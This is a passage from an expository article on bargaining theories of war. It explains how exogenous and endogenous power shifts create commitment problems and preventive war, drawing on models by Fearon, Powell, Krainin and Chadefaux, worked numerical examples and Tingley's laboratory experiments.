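# Exogenous and endogenous power shifts in bargaining theories of war

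## War as failed bargaining, and where power comes from in the models

Bargaining theories of war treat war as a negotiation that broke down. Two states want the same thing, such as a strip of territory or a say over a neighbour's policy, and each can either settle or fight for it. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Political scientists took up the idea in mathematical form in the mid-1990s, especially after *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) stated the literature's central puzzle. Like most later work, the article treats each state as a single decision-maker who weighs costs and benefits. Fearon does not deny that wars are started by irrational leaders, or by leaders who leave the costs to their soldiers, but asks whether war could happen without them.

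### The inefficiency puzzle

Wars kill people, use up money, and often destroy part of what is in dispute. The two states could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war ends in and kept what the fighting destroyed. Why they fight instead is called the inefficiency puzzle. The puzzle applies even when a government wanted the war and thought it worth fighting, because the government would have done better to get the same result without a war. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides missed a settlement that both would have preferred, not just that a state expected to gain from fighting.

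Suppose two states dispute a good worth 1. If they fight, the weaker state has a 30% chance of taking all of it and the stronger a 70% chance, but the war destroys a fifth of the good whoever wins, which is the cost of war. On average, the weaker state gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from fighting and the stronger gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. These add up to only 0.80 because the war destroys the other 0.20. Any peaceful split that gives the weaker state more than 0.24 and the stronger more than 0.56 leaves both better off than fighting, so the weaker state's share can lie anywhere between 0.24 and 0.44, an interval called the bargaining range.

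*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general form of the bargaining range. If a state wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the good, both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives that state a share between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*. The odds of victory determine where the range sits, and its width is exactly *d*. If the weaker state wins with probability 0.3 and war destroys only a fiftieth of the good, there is still a range, from 0.294 to 0.314.

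Fearon uses a $100 example to show that both sides can prefer a bargain to war. Two players can divide the money or fight, in which case each pays $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

Where the settlement falls in the range depends on who makes the offers. In the simplest game that Powell considers, one state makes a single final offer and the other accepts it or fights. With the numbers above, a stronger state making the offer would give the weaker one 0.24, just enough to prevent it from fighting, and keep 0.76, compared with the 0.56 it would get from war. The proposer gets everything saved by avoiding war. A proposer who knows exactly what the other side would accept will therefore always prefer conceding it to fighting, however large the concession. This result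 creates a difficulty for one of the main explanations of war.

The bargaining range assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the good in dispute can be divided. Some goods are hard to divide, such as the Spanish throne, which was at the center of the dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepts that an indivisible good could in principle cause a war between rational states. He doubts that it often does, because states can usually offer money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link one issue to another.

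Powell denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war. The two states could draw lots with the same 30 and 70% odds that war would give them. Their expected shares would then be 0.30 and 0.70 instead of 0.24 and 0.56, because a draw destroys nothing. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if neither can go to court afterwards. On this view, the same argument applies to leaders who like to gamble, since they too would prefer the lottery without the destruction.

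### Private information and commitment problems

Two answers to the puzzle remain, and one is private information. Each state knows things about its own army and its own willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose the stronger state in the example still believes it has a 70% chance of winning, while the weaker one, because of weapons it has kept secret, puts its own chance at 60%. They now demand at least 0.56 and 0.48, which add up to more than there is to share. Lack of information alone would not explain a war, because the two states could tell each other what they know. But a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength or resolve, and a state with a secret plan of attack would ruin the plan by describing it. Fearon's explanation therefore requires both private information and an incentive to misrepresent it.

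The other answer is a commitment problem. Here both states know everything that matters and can see a settlement that they would both prefer to war. It fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can hold that state to its word. Courts and police enforce many promises within a country, but there is no such authority between states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers in a town with no effective sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so each has little reason to trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

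In a commitment problem, states can go to war without misjudging each other. Their intentions are common knowledge and may be quite ordinary, so this account differs from the common explanation that states fight because they distrust each other's intentions. The promise is worthless because the promising state's position will give it reason to break the promise when the time comes to keep it.

Most of the early formal work dealt with private information. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell explains why that came to seem insufficient. If a proposer with full knowledge always makes a final offer that buys the other side off, then learning more about an enemy should always make peace more likely. In the 1930s it had the opposite effect. British officials were at first deeply unsure what Hitler wanted, but after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia they grew more confident that they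 could not accommodate him. Private information also seems a poor explanation for long civil wars. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, cites figures by which a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and it is hard to believe that after ten years of fighting the two sides still have important secrets about their strength.

Powell's survey calls the turn to commitment problems a research "bet" on limited evidence, and allows that private information may well explain how many wars begin. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Fearon had already conceded something close to this, since anarchy and secrecy are present even when there is no war. To explain why one rivalry ends in war and another does not, a theory needs a factor that varies from case to case. In the work on commitment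 problems, that factor is usually a power shift, a change over time in what each state could expect to get by fighting.

### Preventive and preemptive war

If the weaker state's chance of winning in the example rises from 30% to 60%, its bargaining range moves from between 0.24 and 0.44 to between 0.48 and 0.68. Every share in the old range is less than it could get by fighting after the rise, so it will demand more. Its rival can foresee this demand, and can foresee having to accept it because doing so will by then be better than war. If the rise is large and quick enough compared with the cost of war, the rival may prefer to fight now, while the odds still favour it.

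That is a preventive war, a war begun to prevent an adverse power shift. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is strong, rather than because it expects to be attacked later, as the usual account holds. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had dominated the oil market, it would have had a great deal of bargaining leverage over the United States.

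Preemptive war arises instead from an advantage to striking first. Suppose the weaker state in the example wins 43% of the time if it attacks and only 17% if the other side does. The weaker state will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.344 of the good, and the stronger state will refrain only if the weaker one has at most 0.336. No split keeps both at peace, although both would still prefer many splits to a war. In general, if fighting destroys a fifth of the good, no split keeps the peace once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. A state preempts because war seems close and it wants to strike first, whereas it fights a preventive war because it expects its rival to grow stronger, even if the rival isn't planning an attack.

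Official labels are a poor guide to motive, because governments that strike first tend to prefer the word "preemptive", which sounds more like self-defence. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause war, because the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same military technology, and worries about striking first came late in the July crisis. Preventive motives seem more common. The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's more cautious reading of 1914, fear of growing Russian military power made German leaders readier to risk a general war, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

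Powell shows that the two kinds of war share a mechanism. When there is an advantage to striking first, a state that keeps negotiating instead of attacking gives that advantage to its opponent, so in this case the power shift results from the state's own decision to negotiate.

### Power that moves and power that someone moves

In many of the best-known models, the power shift is exogenous, meaning that it happens whatever the states in the model do. The rising state is more likely to win a war next year than this year, and neither government can change that. Uneven economic growth is the usual example. An endogenous power shift results from a choice made inside the model. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous and come from military investment. If this is right, models with exogenous shifts describe the less common case.

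Political scientists' habit of taking power as given comes partly from a division of labour with economists. Powell observes in the survey that political scientists tended to model the decision to fight and leave the distribution of power outside the model, whereas economists modelled the choice between arms and consumption ("guns versus butter") and left out the decision to fight. Powell also gives a reason to be uneasy about taking power as given. A power shift must be very large to cause war, and a state that sees one coming could offset at least part of it by shifting spending toward arms.

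Endogenous power covers several different choices. One is to concede a good that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which were worth little in themselves but which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use his new position to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models such cases by letting the current division of territory determine the states' future odds of victory, so every concession also moves the bargaining range.

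States may instead negotiate over their capabilities directly. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, separates benefits, which a state values for their own sake, from capabilities, which matter only because they change the odds in a war. A government can offer to give up missiles instead of territory. The United States and the Soviet Union made this kind of bargain in their 1987 treaty renouncing intermediate-range missiles. In Chadefaux's account, the Cuban missile crisis also ended in such a bargain. As with territory, both sides have to agree.

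A state can invest unilaterally, building a new weapon or enlarging its army without its rival's agreement. The literature calls this state the target because its rival, the deterrer, may attack to stop the programme. In the other two cases both states can see the change in power, but here the deterrer may have to guess at it and may not know that the programme exists.

The source of a power shift matters because a state that can choose whether to cause one has a good reason not to if it might be attacked as a result. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down through the same mechanism whether the shift comes from outside or from a territorial concession, and that a large, rapid shift is dangerous either way. But that result concerns what happens when such a shift is already coming. Chadefaux raises this objection to the standard models, asking why a rising state would not give up some of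 its future strength today if doing so would keep it from being attacked. Fearon had noted the possibility in passing and compared it to the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

The rising state, for its part, may think that it can finish its programme before anyone notices, or that its rival will not really fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's two explanations to the race for AI far beyond human ability and argues that they imply a significant risk of war before any state gets there. For territory, weapons and AI alike, it remains an open question whether the models still predict war when the rise is itself a choice.

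## When a rival's rise is simply given

In a bargaining game with a single offer, a proposer who knows what its opponent will accept always does better to make an acceptable offer than to fight. But real rivals bargain repeatedly, and what one of them will concede later depends on how strong it has become. Fearon (1995) modeled two states that divide the same territory in every period while one of them grows stronger. Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) worked out the general rule behind Fearon's result, and his 2006 article applied it more fully to war. In these models, neither state chooses the rise, and both know in advance how large it will be and when it will come.

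### The condition for war

Suppose the disputed good, perhaps a province and its revenue, yields benefits worth 1 in every period forever. Both states value future benefits slightly less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain next period is worth 95% of the same gain today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + … = 20. In general, the sum is 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.

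In each period the states can agree on a division for that period, but they cannot bind themselves to any later one. Either state can also fight, which ends the bargaining permanently. The winner takes the whole stream, less the fraction *d* that the war destroys, and the loser gets nothing. With the figures used before, a 30% chance of victory for the weaker state and a fifth of the stream destroyed, war today is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 20 = 4.8 to the weaker state and 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to the stronger. Powell describes these amounts as what each state can "lock in" by fighting. They add up to 16 because war destroys 4 of the stream's total value of 20.

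Now suppose the weaker state's chance of winning rises by *D* next period and stays at the new level. If *D* is 0.3, that state's chance doubles to 60%, and fighting will then be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to it. It will accept no settlement worth less than that, so from next period on the declining state can get at most 20 − 9.6 = 10.4, which is worth 9.88 today. This period the declining state can get at most 1, because the rising state cannot hand over more than the whole good. Peace is therefore worth at most 10.88 to the declining state, which fights now because fighting is worth 11.2.

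If *D* is only 0.2, the rising state will be able to lock in 8 next period. That leaves up to 12 for the declining state, so waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4 to it. In Powell's version of the game, the declining state makes all the offers, so it gets the full 12.4 and peace holds.

To state the rule generally, write M₁(0) and M₁(1) for what the rising state can lock in this period and next, M₂(0) for what the declining state can lock in now, and B for the value of the whole stream. The declining state fights if

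M₂(0) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(1)].

The stream is worth one period's good plus its own discounted value, so B = 1 + δB and the right-hand side equals B − δM₁(1). Moving δM₁(1) to the left and subtracting M₁(0) from both sides gives what Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

δM₁(1) − M₁(0) > B − [M₁(0) + M₂(0)].

The left side is the one-period power shift, measured as the growth in what the rising state could get by fighting. The right side is the surplus that the two states save by not fighting. With *D* at 0.3, the shift is 0.95 × 9.6 − 4.8 = 4.32, which exceeds the surplus of 4. With *D* at 0.2, the shift is only 2.8. Powell also explains the condition in terms of claims. With *D* at 0.3, the declining state can insist on 11.2 by fighting today, and the rising state can insist on an amount next period that is worth 9.12 today. The two claims total 20.32, but there is only 20 to share.

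Substituting the formulas for the lock-ins and letting the discount factor approach 1, as it does for very patient states, reduces the condition to

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The more destructive a war would be, the more the rival's chance of winning has to rise to satisfy the condition. If war destroys a fifth of the good, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points (about 28 at a discount factor of 0.95). The threshold is about 11 points if war destroys a tenth and little more than two if it destroys a fiftieth. If war destroys half or more, even a rise from no chance to certain victory is not enough.

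Powell also points out that the condition can never hold when the states face the same situation every period. If *D* is zero, the left-hand side is negative and the right-hand side is at least zero, so anarchy alone is not enough to cause a war.

### Why the rising state cannot help itself

The rising state gets only 4.8 from war in this example, whereas its position would improve rapidly under peace, so it would give up a great deal to avoid being attacked. Suppose it offers the declining state 0.6 of the good in every period. The deal would be worth 12 to the declining state and 8 to the rising state, more than either would get from war. But one period later the rising state could get 9.6 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 8. It would demand at least 0.48 of the good each period instead of the agreed 0.4, and the declining state would give in because war would by then be the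 worse option for it.

The rising state can credibly offer the whole good today and 0.52 of it in each later period. This offer is worth 10.88 to the declining state, 0.32 less than it can get by fighting. The rising state would willingly make up the difference, about a third of one period's good, because peace would leave it a future worth 9.12. But it has already offered everything that exists today, and it can't credibly promise more of the future good because it will have no reason to give up its share when the time comes.

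Most of the difficulty comes from this limit on what a state can hand over at once. If the rising state could borrow a little more than 0.32 from a third party, give it to the declining state and repay the loan from its later share, the declining state would be better off keeping the peace. A lender may have more reason than the declining state to trust the rising one, because a state that defaults on its debts finds it harder to borrow again. But the basic model has no lenders, and it is not obvious who would finance such a transfer between two states close to war.

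In this model, the rising state can restrain itself only by promising not to exploit its strength. It cannot choose to grow more slowly or not at all, because *D* is fixed in advance. Chadefaux objects that such a state might give up some of its coming strength, but the model excludes that option.

The trap also arises within states. Powell finds it in a model of coups by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a poor majority holds power and a rich elite can overthrow it cheaply only during an economic crisis. The majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes. But taxes cannot go below zero, so one year of relief is not enough, and everyone knows the majority will raise taxes again once the crisis and the threat of a coup have passed. The elite therefore stages a coup during the crisis. Powell also finds the trap in Fearon's model of civil wars, where rebels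 fight because the government is weak now and will probably be strong again soon, when it would take back any autonomy it had granted.

Powell considers Rui de Figueiredo's work on American politics the best direct evidence for the mechanism. De Figueiredo predicts that a party that rarely wins office will use its time in power to limit what its successors can do, even if this somewhat weakens its own policies. He found that fiscal conservatives in weak electoral positions were more likely than others to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending. Rapid shifts in power are also easier to explain in electoral politics, where one election can turn a minority party into the majority, while it is less clear what could shift military power so fast.

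### Who gains from peace, and how patient the states are

The example with *D* at 0.2 ended in peace because the declining state made the offers and so kept everything the two sides saved by not fighting. If the rising state makes the offers instead, then after its rise it will offer the declining state only what that state could get from war, which is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.6 to the declining state, less than the 11.2 it can get by fighting now, so it fights. Under these rules, a rise of about three percentage points is enough to cause a war, compared with 28 when the declining state makes the offers.

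When the inefficiency condition holds, war occurs no matter which state makes the offers, because the condition is already based on the best terms the declining state could get. If the shift in power is too small to meet the condition, whether war occurs depends on how the two states would later divide the gains from peace. The rising state also cannot be trusted to keep a promise to divide them generously.

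In Fearon's original version the rising state makes the offers, and war costs each side a fixed sum, paid once, in place of a fraction of the good. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and war costs the declining state *c*, there is war when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

As the discount factor approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero. Sufficiently patient states will therefore fight over any rise, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely neighbours with different growth rates go to war. This happens partly because the cost of war is paid only once, so it becomes trivial relative to an endless stream of benefits. Powell made this criticism of Fearon's related model of bargaining over territory, where even a tiny jump in power could start a war between patient states. If war instead destroys a fraction of the benefits, it stays costly however patient the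 states are, and only a fairly large jump in power can start one.

In both versions, patience makes preventive war more likely. At a discount factor of 0.4, the stream in the example is worth only 1.67, and war is worth 0.93 to the declining state. It would rather take the whole good today than fight, even if it expected to get nothing afterwards. At 0.95, it cares a good deal about the long decline that follows. This reverses a familiar result from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cheat the other in every round. Players who expect to meet many more times have more reason to cooperate, since each can punish cheating later. Advice to lengthen the "shadow of the future" comes from that game, but a longer shadow gives a state that expects its rival to overtake it more reason to attack.

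### Slow rises and uncertain ones

Powell doubted that ordinary economic growth could cause wars through this mechanism. Differences in growth rates seem to shift military power too slowly for the change in any one period to exceed the surplus from peace, although realistic numbers are extremely hard to choose for so simple a model. His doubt is consistent with Debs and Monteiro's view that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment.

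Krainin (2015) replied with a condition that covers more than one period. Relatively slow shifts can also cause a preventive war, provided they persist. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes up by ten points a period for four periods, from 30% to 70%, and then stays there. Each step is far below the 28 points that a one-off rise would need to cause war, but the declining state can anticipate the whole rise. The most it can get from peace is the whole good in each of the first four periods, worth 3.71, followed by its best terms against a rival with a 70% chance of victory, worth 7.17 today. The total of 10.88 is less than the 11.2 it can expect from fighting at once.

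The more patient the states are, the slower the rise that can lead to war. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rise of two points a period for twenty periods is enough. If a period is a year, that rate no longer looks absurd for a fast-growing economy. Krainin presents the result as a bridge to the older power transition theory, which traces major wars to one great power slowly catching up with another. Bargaining models had seemed to explain little about such cases.

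Krainin also finds that a power shift may cause war only after a delay. In the simplest case, both sides foresee a rise that has not started, such as the same four-step climb due to begin in five years. Until then, waiting does not reduce the declining state's chance of victory, and each year of peace preserves the fifth of the good that a war would destroy. The declining state does best to keep the peace for now and attack just before the climb begins. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that an expected shift will not lead to war.

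Powell describes another way war can start without a large shift in power. Most bargaining models treat weapons as free, but a state that wants to deter an attack has to pay for its forces every year. If this costs enough compared with a war, the state may prefer to attack and try to remove the threat permanently, even if the balance of power is not changing. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried in a letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

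All of these calculations assume that the declining state knows how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption. In its model, states must estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and they revise their estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than models with perfect foresight predict. A sudden improvement in one state's position, which much writing on preventive war calls a "window of opportunity", is also less dangerous than those models imply.

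Suppose the declining state in the example does not know whether its rival's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 60% or stay where it is. Peace is worth 15.44 to the declining state if nothing changes, because it will keep getting good terms, and 10.88 if the rise comes. Fighting now is worth 11.2 in either case, so it should attack only if it thinks the rise is more than 93% likely. But if the rival's chance might go to 90%, a 47% probability of that rise is enough to justify an attack. Uncertainty therefore does most to prevent wars in which the declining state would gain only a little by fighting even if the rise were certain, and it protects a rising state much less when the possible rise is very large.

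This also makes the theory hard to test against history. *Peaceful Uncertainty* reports support for its model in data on power shifts and interstate wars. But as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected the balance of power to change, and the usual data record only the actual balance. The two can differ, as when a leader fights over a rise that never comes or ignores one that does.

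### What the fighting is supposed to settle

The models assume that war is decisive. One side wins and takes everything, and the commitment problem ends because the loser is eliminated. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that most wars do not end this way. Of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, 67 ended with both sides still able to fight. If two states stop fighting while one is still rising, it is unclear what the war achieved, or in what sense the commitment problem caused it. They could not hold each other to a peace before the war, and they still cannot unless something has changed.

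Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model breaks a war into battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. The power shift comes from the advantage of a surprise attack. Each battle uses up some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. The threat of a long and ruinous war could deter a surprise attack, but this threat is not believable at first because both states would want to make peace as soon as they could. The prospect of an early peace reduces the attacker's expected losses, which makes a surprise attack more tempting. As the fighting destroys more of what there is to win, continuing the war becomes less attractive to an attacker, and at certain points the threat to resist becomes strong enough to support a settlement. By then both states may be worse off than if they had given up the disputed prize at the start.

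In this account a large, rapid shift is not sufficient for war, because the states' own strategies determine how large the shift is. Explaining a particular war would therefore require showing why the states did not use strategies that made the shift smaller. The objection applies more strongly to a first-strike advantage than to economic growth, which no battlefield strategy will slow unless the war badly damages the growing economy. But it does show that the standard calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a state can lock in its share by fighting. If victory in the example protected the declining state for only ten years, the 11.2 would be an overestimate, and the state would have less reason to attack.

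### The model in the laboratory

Historians cannot observe or vary how much leaders care about the future, but an experimenter can vary how much future gains matter to players. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had students play Fearon's game for money and changed only how likely the game was to continue after each period. This probability works like a discount factor, since players have to discount gains from periods that may never come.

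The players met anonymously in pairs. The rising player offered the other a share of a good worth one point. If the other rejected the offer, both players lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided who got the whole good. The winner then collected a point in every period until the game stopped. The rising player had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance in every later one. After each period, the game continued with probability 0.7 for half of the 72 students and 0.3 for the other half. Each student played all eleven others in the session, then played them all again, and each point was worth a dollar.

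The predictions for the two groups differ sharply. In the long game, the declining player should reject any first offer. Rejecting is worth 2.13 points on average, while accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the offer is the whole good, because the rising player will offer only 0.24 from the second period on. In the short game, rejecting is worth 0.8 points, and a first offer of 0.73 is enough to make accepting worth as much.

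Tingley's results lean the right way without coming close to these predictions:

| First-period offers rejected | Long game (0.7) | Short game (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

The difference over all offers was absent in the first round and only marginally significant in the second (p = 0.08, one-tailed). Generous offers are a fairer test because rising players in the short game offered too little, averaging 0.56 in the first round and 0.63 in the second, and in theory a declining player should reject offers that low. Among offers of 0.7 or more, the difference was large in both rounds, and in the second it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. An independent experiment by Michael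 McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, which used a different model, also found that a longer future led to more costly conflict.

The levels fit much less well. In the long game, students accepted more than a third of the offers, though the theory predicts that every offer will fail. In the short game, they rejected about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more, although some of these were just under the 0.73 that the theory requires. Tingley thinks the players were learning, since their behaviour moved toward the predictions with practice. In a follow-up with a game theory class, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were nine percentage points more likely to reject a first offer than students who had not. The margin of error ran from minus 5 to plus 25 points, so the lecture may have made no difference.

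The subjects were students playing for a few dollars, a very different situation from cabinets deciding on war. A more important limit for the theory is that the chance of winning always jumped by 40 points. The experiment therefore supports the role of patience but does not test the claim that a shift must exceed some size to cause a war. The rising player also had no choice about the jump. Tingley mentions Chadefaux's finding that bargaining over power can remove the commitment problem, and hoped to test such remedies in later experiments.

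## When states can bargain over power itself

Land is valuable in itself, and it also supplies taxes, recruits and defensible ground. A state that gives up land today will bargain from a weaker position tomorrow and may have to give up more. In Fearon's 1996 model, the current division of territory sets each state's odds of winning a war, so power shifts only when one state lets the other have more land. The size of the shift therefore depends on what both states accept.

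Fearon finds that if power changes smoothly with territory, a state will make concessions rather than fight at the start, even when it can see that each concession will make the next unavoidable. Many people concluded from Chamberlain's surrender to Hitler at Munich that such concessions never stop, and a state that expects this might seem to have good reason to fight immediately.

### One slice at a time

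In each round one state, the proposer, announces a division of the territory, and the other, the responder, accepts it or goes to war. The announcement can be pictured as a land grab that the responder can reverse only by force. If the responder fights at once, the odds of victory depend on the old division, because the proposer has had no time to turn its new land into military strength. If the responder accepts, the odds in the next round depend on the new division. War imposes a fixed, one-time cost on each side, and the winner keeps all the territory.

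Suppose the territory yields 1 per round and the discount factor is 0.9, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. Each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and a war would cost the responder 1. From an even split, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the responder. If the proposer demands a share of 0.51, the responder can accept, keep 0.49 this round, and fight in the next round with a 49% chance of winning. That war would be worth 3.9 then, or 3.51 today, so accepting is worth 0.49 + 3.51 = 4 and the responder gains nothing by refusing. If the proposer demanded 0.52, accepting would be worth only 3.9, and the responder would fight.

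The next round starts from 0.51, and the proposer takes another hundredth. After forty rounds the responder holds a tenth of the territory, and fighting for it is worth nothing. Fearon observes that a state reduced that far would rather go out of existence quietly than be punished in a war it will almost surely lose.

In general, if the proposer holds a share *x* and wins with probability *p*(*x*), its next demand *x*′ is the one that makes the responder's two options equal:

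(1 − *p*(*x*))/(1 − δ) − *c* = (1 − *x*′) + δ[(1 − *p*(*x*′))/(1 − δ) − *c*].

The left side is what the responder gets by fighting now, at a cost *c*. The right side is one round of peace followed by the chance to fight later on worse odds. When *p*(*x*) = *x*, this reduces to

*x*′ = *x* + *c*(1 − δ)²,

which gives the 0.01 in the example.

War doesn't occur, because the proposer can always find a demand that leaves the responder indifferent between accepting and fighting. A smaller demand takes less land from the responder now and less power later, so a demand that does this must exist if *p* is continuous. It can be negative, meaning the proposer gives land away. The proposer wants to make this demand because, as in the single-offer game, it collects everything the two states save by not fighting.

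The responder's foresight does slow its losses, however. If land had no effect on power, the responder in this example would give up 0.1 at once and nothing afterwards. Because land does affect power, it gives up only 0.01 per round, but the demands continue, and after ten rounds it has lost the same 0.1. Greater patience makes the loss per round smaller still, at 0.0025 when the discount factor is 0.95. Patience only slows the decline here, whereas it made the declining state attack when the rise in power was exogenous.

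Where the slicing ends depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. If an extra point of territory adds only half a point to the chance of winning, a small state can still defend itself fairly well, which scholars call defence dominance. With the other numbers unchanged, the proposer's share then settles at 0.7, whether it started at 0.5 or 0.9. If an extra point of territory adds two points, offence is dominant and there is no such stable division. A proposer that starts above 0.4 absorbs its rival, while one that starts below 0.4 must give up land each round until it has almost none, even though it makes all the offers.

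Fearon finds that offence dominance weakens resistance to the first small demand, even though it makes the consequences of yielding much worse, because each small concession leaves the weaker side still easier to coerce. Broadly the same patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure in which either state may fight in any round, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction and neither state is content with every possible division. Fearon also suggests that small states should disappear in periods when technology favours offence, though he admits that this takes liberties with a model of only two states.

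With more than two states, slicing may need some concealment. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim 2026) studies an aggressor facing two possible victims, each of which would rather surrender than fight alone but would rather fight together than surrender. If the second victim knows that it is next, it joins the first, and the aggressor fails. The aggressor can succeed only if the second victim thinks the first attack might be a purely local quarrel. Perversely, a high cost of attacking gives the second victim more reason to stay out, because it is less likely to be attacked next. Suppose each victim's value to the aggressor is a random number between 0 and 1, and the aggressor starts with the more valuable one, expecting it to surrender. If an attack costs 0.2, there is a two-in-three chance that the second victim is worth attacking too. If it costs 0.6, the chance is one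 in four.

### When power jumps

The peaceful result fails if a small piece of land brings a large military advantage. A state that gives up a river bank, a mountain pass or a position like the Golan Heights might lose much of its ability to defend itself. The proposer can then no longer reduce its demand in small steps until the responder is just willing to accept it.

Suppose a river divides the land evenly between two states, the discount factor is 0.95, and war costs each state 1. The proposer is better at turning resources into arms, so it has a 60% chance of winning a war from its own bank and would have a 65% chance if it held any land on the other. Fighting is worth 11 to the proposer and keeping half the land forever is worth 10, so it prefers war to the current border. Fighting is worth 7 to the responder. If the responder gives up even a metre of its bank, it gets 0.5 this round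 and then faces a rival with a 65% chance of winning, for a total of 6.2. Because this is less than 7, the responder refuses every demand, and the proposer goes to war.

Both states would have preferred a permanent split of 60 to 40, worth 12 and 8. But after crossing the river, the proposer would have an incentive to use its better odds to ask for more. This is again a commitment problem, but here the settlement itself causes the power shift. Even if crossing the river raised the proposer's chance only to 61%, yielding would be worth 6.96 to the responder, still less than 7. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can start a war if the states are patient enough. Land that can only change hands in lumps has the same effect, because every concession is then a jump.

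A jump is not enough to cause war, though. One of the states must also prefer fighting to living with the present division, and if both are equally good at producing military power, this happens only when power is moderately out of balance. Near equality neither state wants to fight, and at the extremes the weaker one isn't worth fighting or has no hope of winning. Diplomats long held that imbalances of power cause wars, and critics replied that the weaker side could simply concede more. Fearon thinks this result answers the critics, because the weaker side might not concede if doing so would leave it open to extortion.

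Powell doubted that small jumps could matter so much. Rivers and ridges are everywhere, so a world in which any of them could cause a war would be a very violent one. Powell again let war destroy a fraction *d* of all future benefits, and a jump large enough to guarantee war must then exceed

*d*/(1 − *d*),

the same threshold as for a rise that nobody chose, or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth.

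For example, suppose the proposer holds four fifths of the land and has a 70% chance of winning a war. The responder is dissatisfied with its fifth, and only a particular ridge would satisfy it. Losing the ridge would cut the proposer's chance of winning to 40%. With the discount factor still at 0.95, fighting is worth 11.2 to the proposer and giving up the ridge is worth at most 10.68, so the proposer fights. If losing the ridge cut the proposer's chance only to 50%, giving it up would be worth up to 12.2 and there would be peace.

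The threshold does less to protect peace than this suggests. In the ridge example, the state that must give ground also makes the offers, so it keeps what peace saves and can set this against its loss of power. In the river example, the state making the demands also makes the offers, so the responder has no such savings to offset its loss. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of everything and that crossing the river raises the proposer's chance of winning from 70% to 75%. The responder gets 4.8 by fighting and only 4.3 by yielding. Powell's appendix confirms that any jump can cause war between patient states in this arrangement, even though war stays costly. Peace therefore depends on who keeps the gains from avoiding war as well as on the cost assumption.

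### Trading the weapons themselves

In both of these models, the states divide land, and their power depends on how they divide it. Chadefaux also lets them bargain over capabilities such as ships and missiles, so an offer specifies a share of the territory and a share of the military resources that will decide the odds of winning a war in the next round.

Without this addition, Chadefaux's model gives the familiar result. There are two periods, and the rising state makes the offers. If its chance of winning goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and a war would cost the declining state *c*, there is war whenever

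*p*₂ > [(1 + δ)*p*₁ + (1 − δ)*c*]/δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a cost of 0.2 to each side, and a rise from 30% to 80% in the rising state's chance of winning, the threshold is about 66%, so the rise is too large for peace. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.13 to the declining state, while the best it could get from peace is the whole territory for one period and nothing in the next, worth 1.

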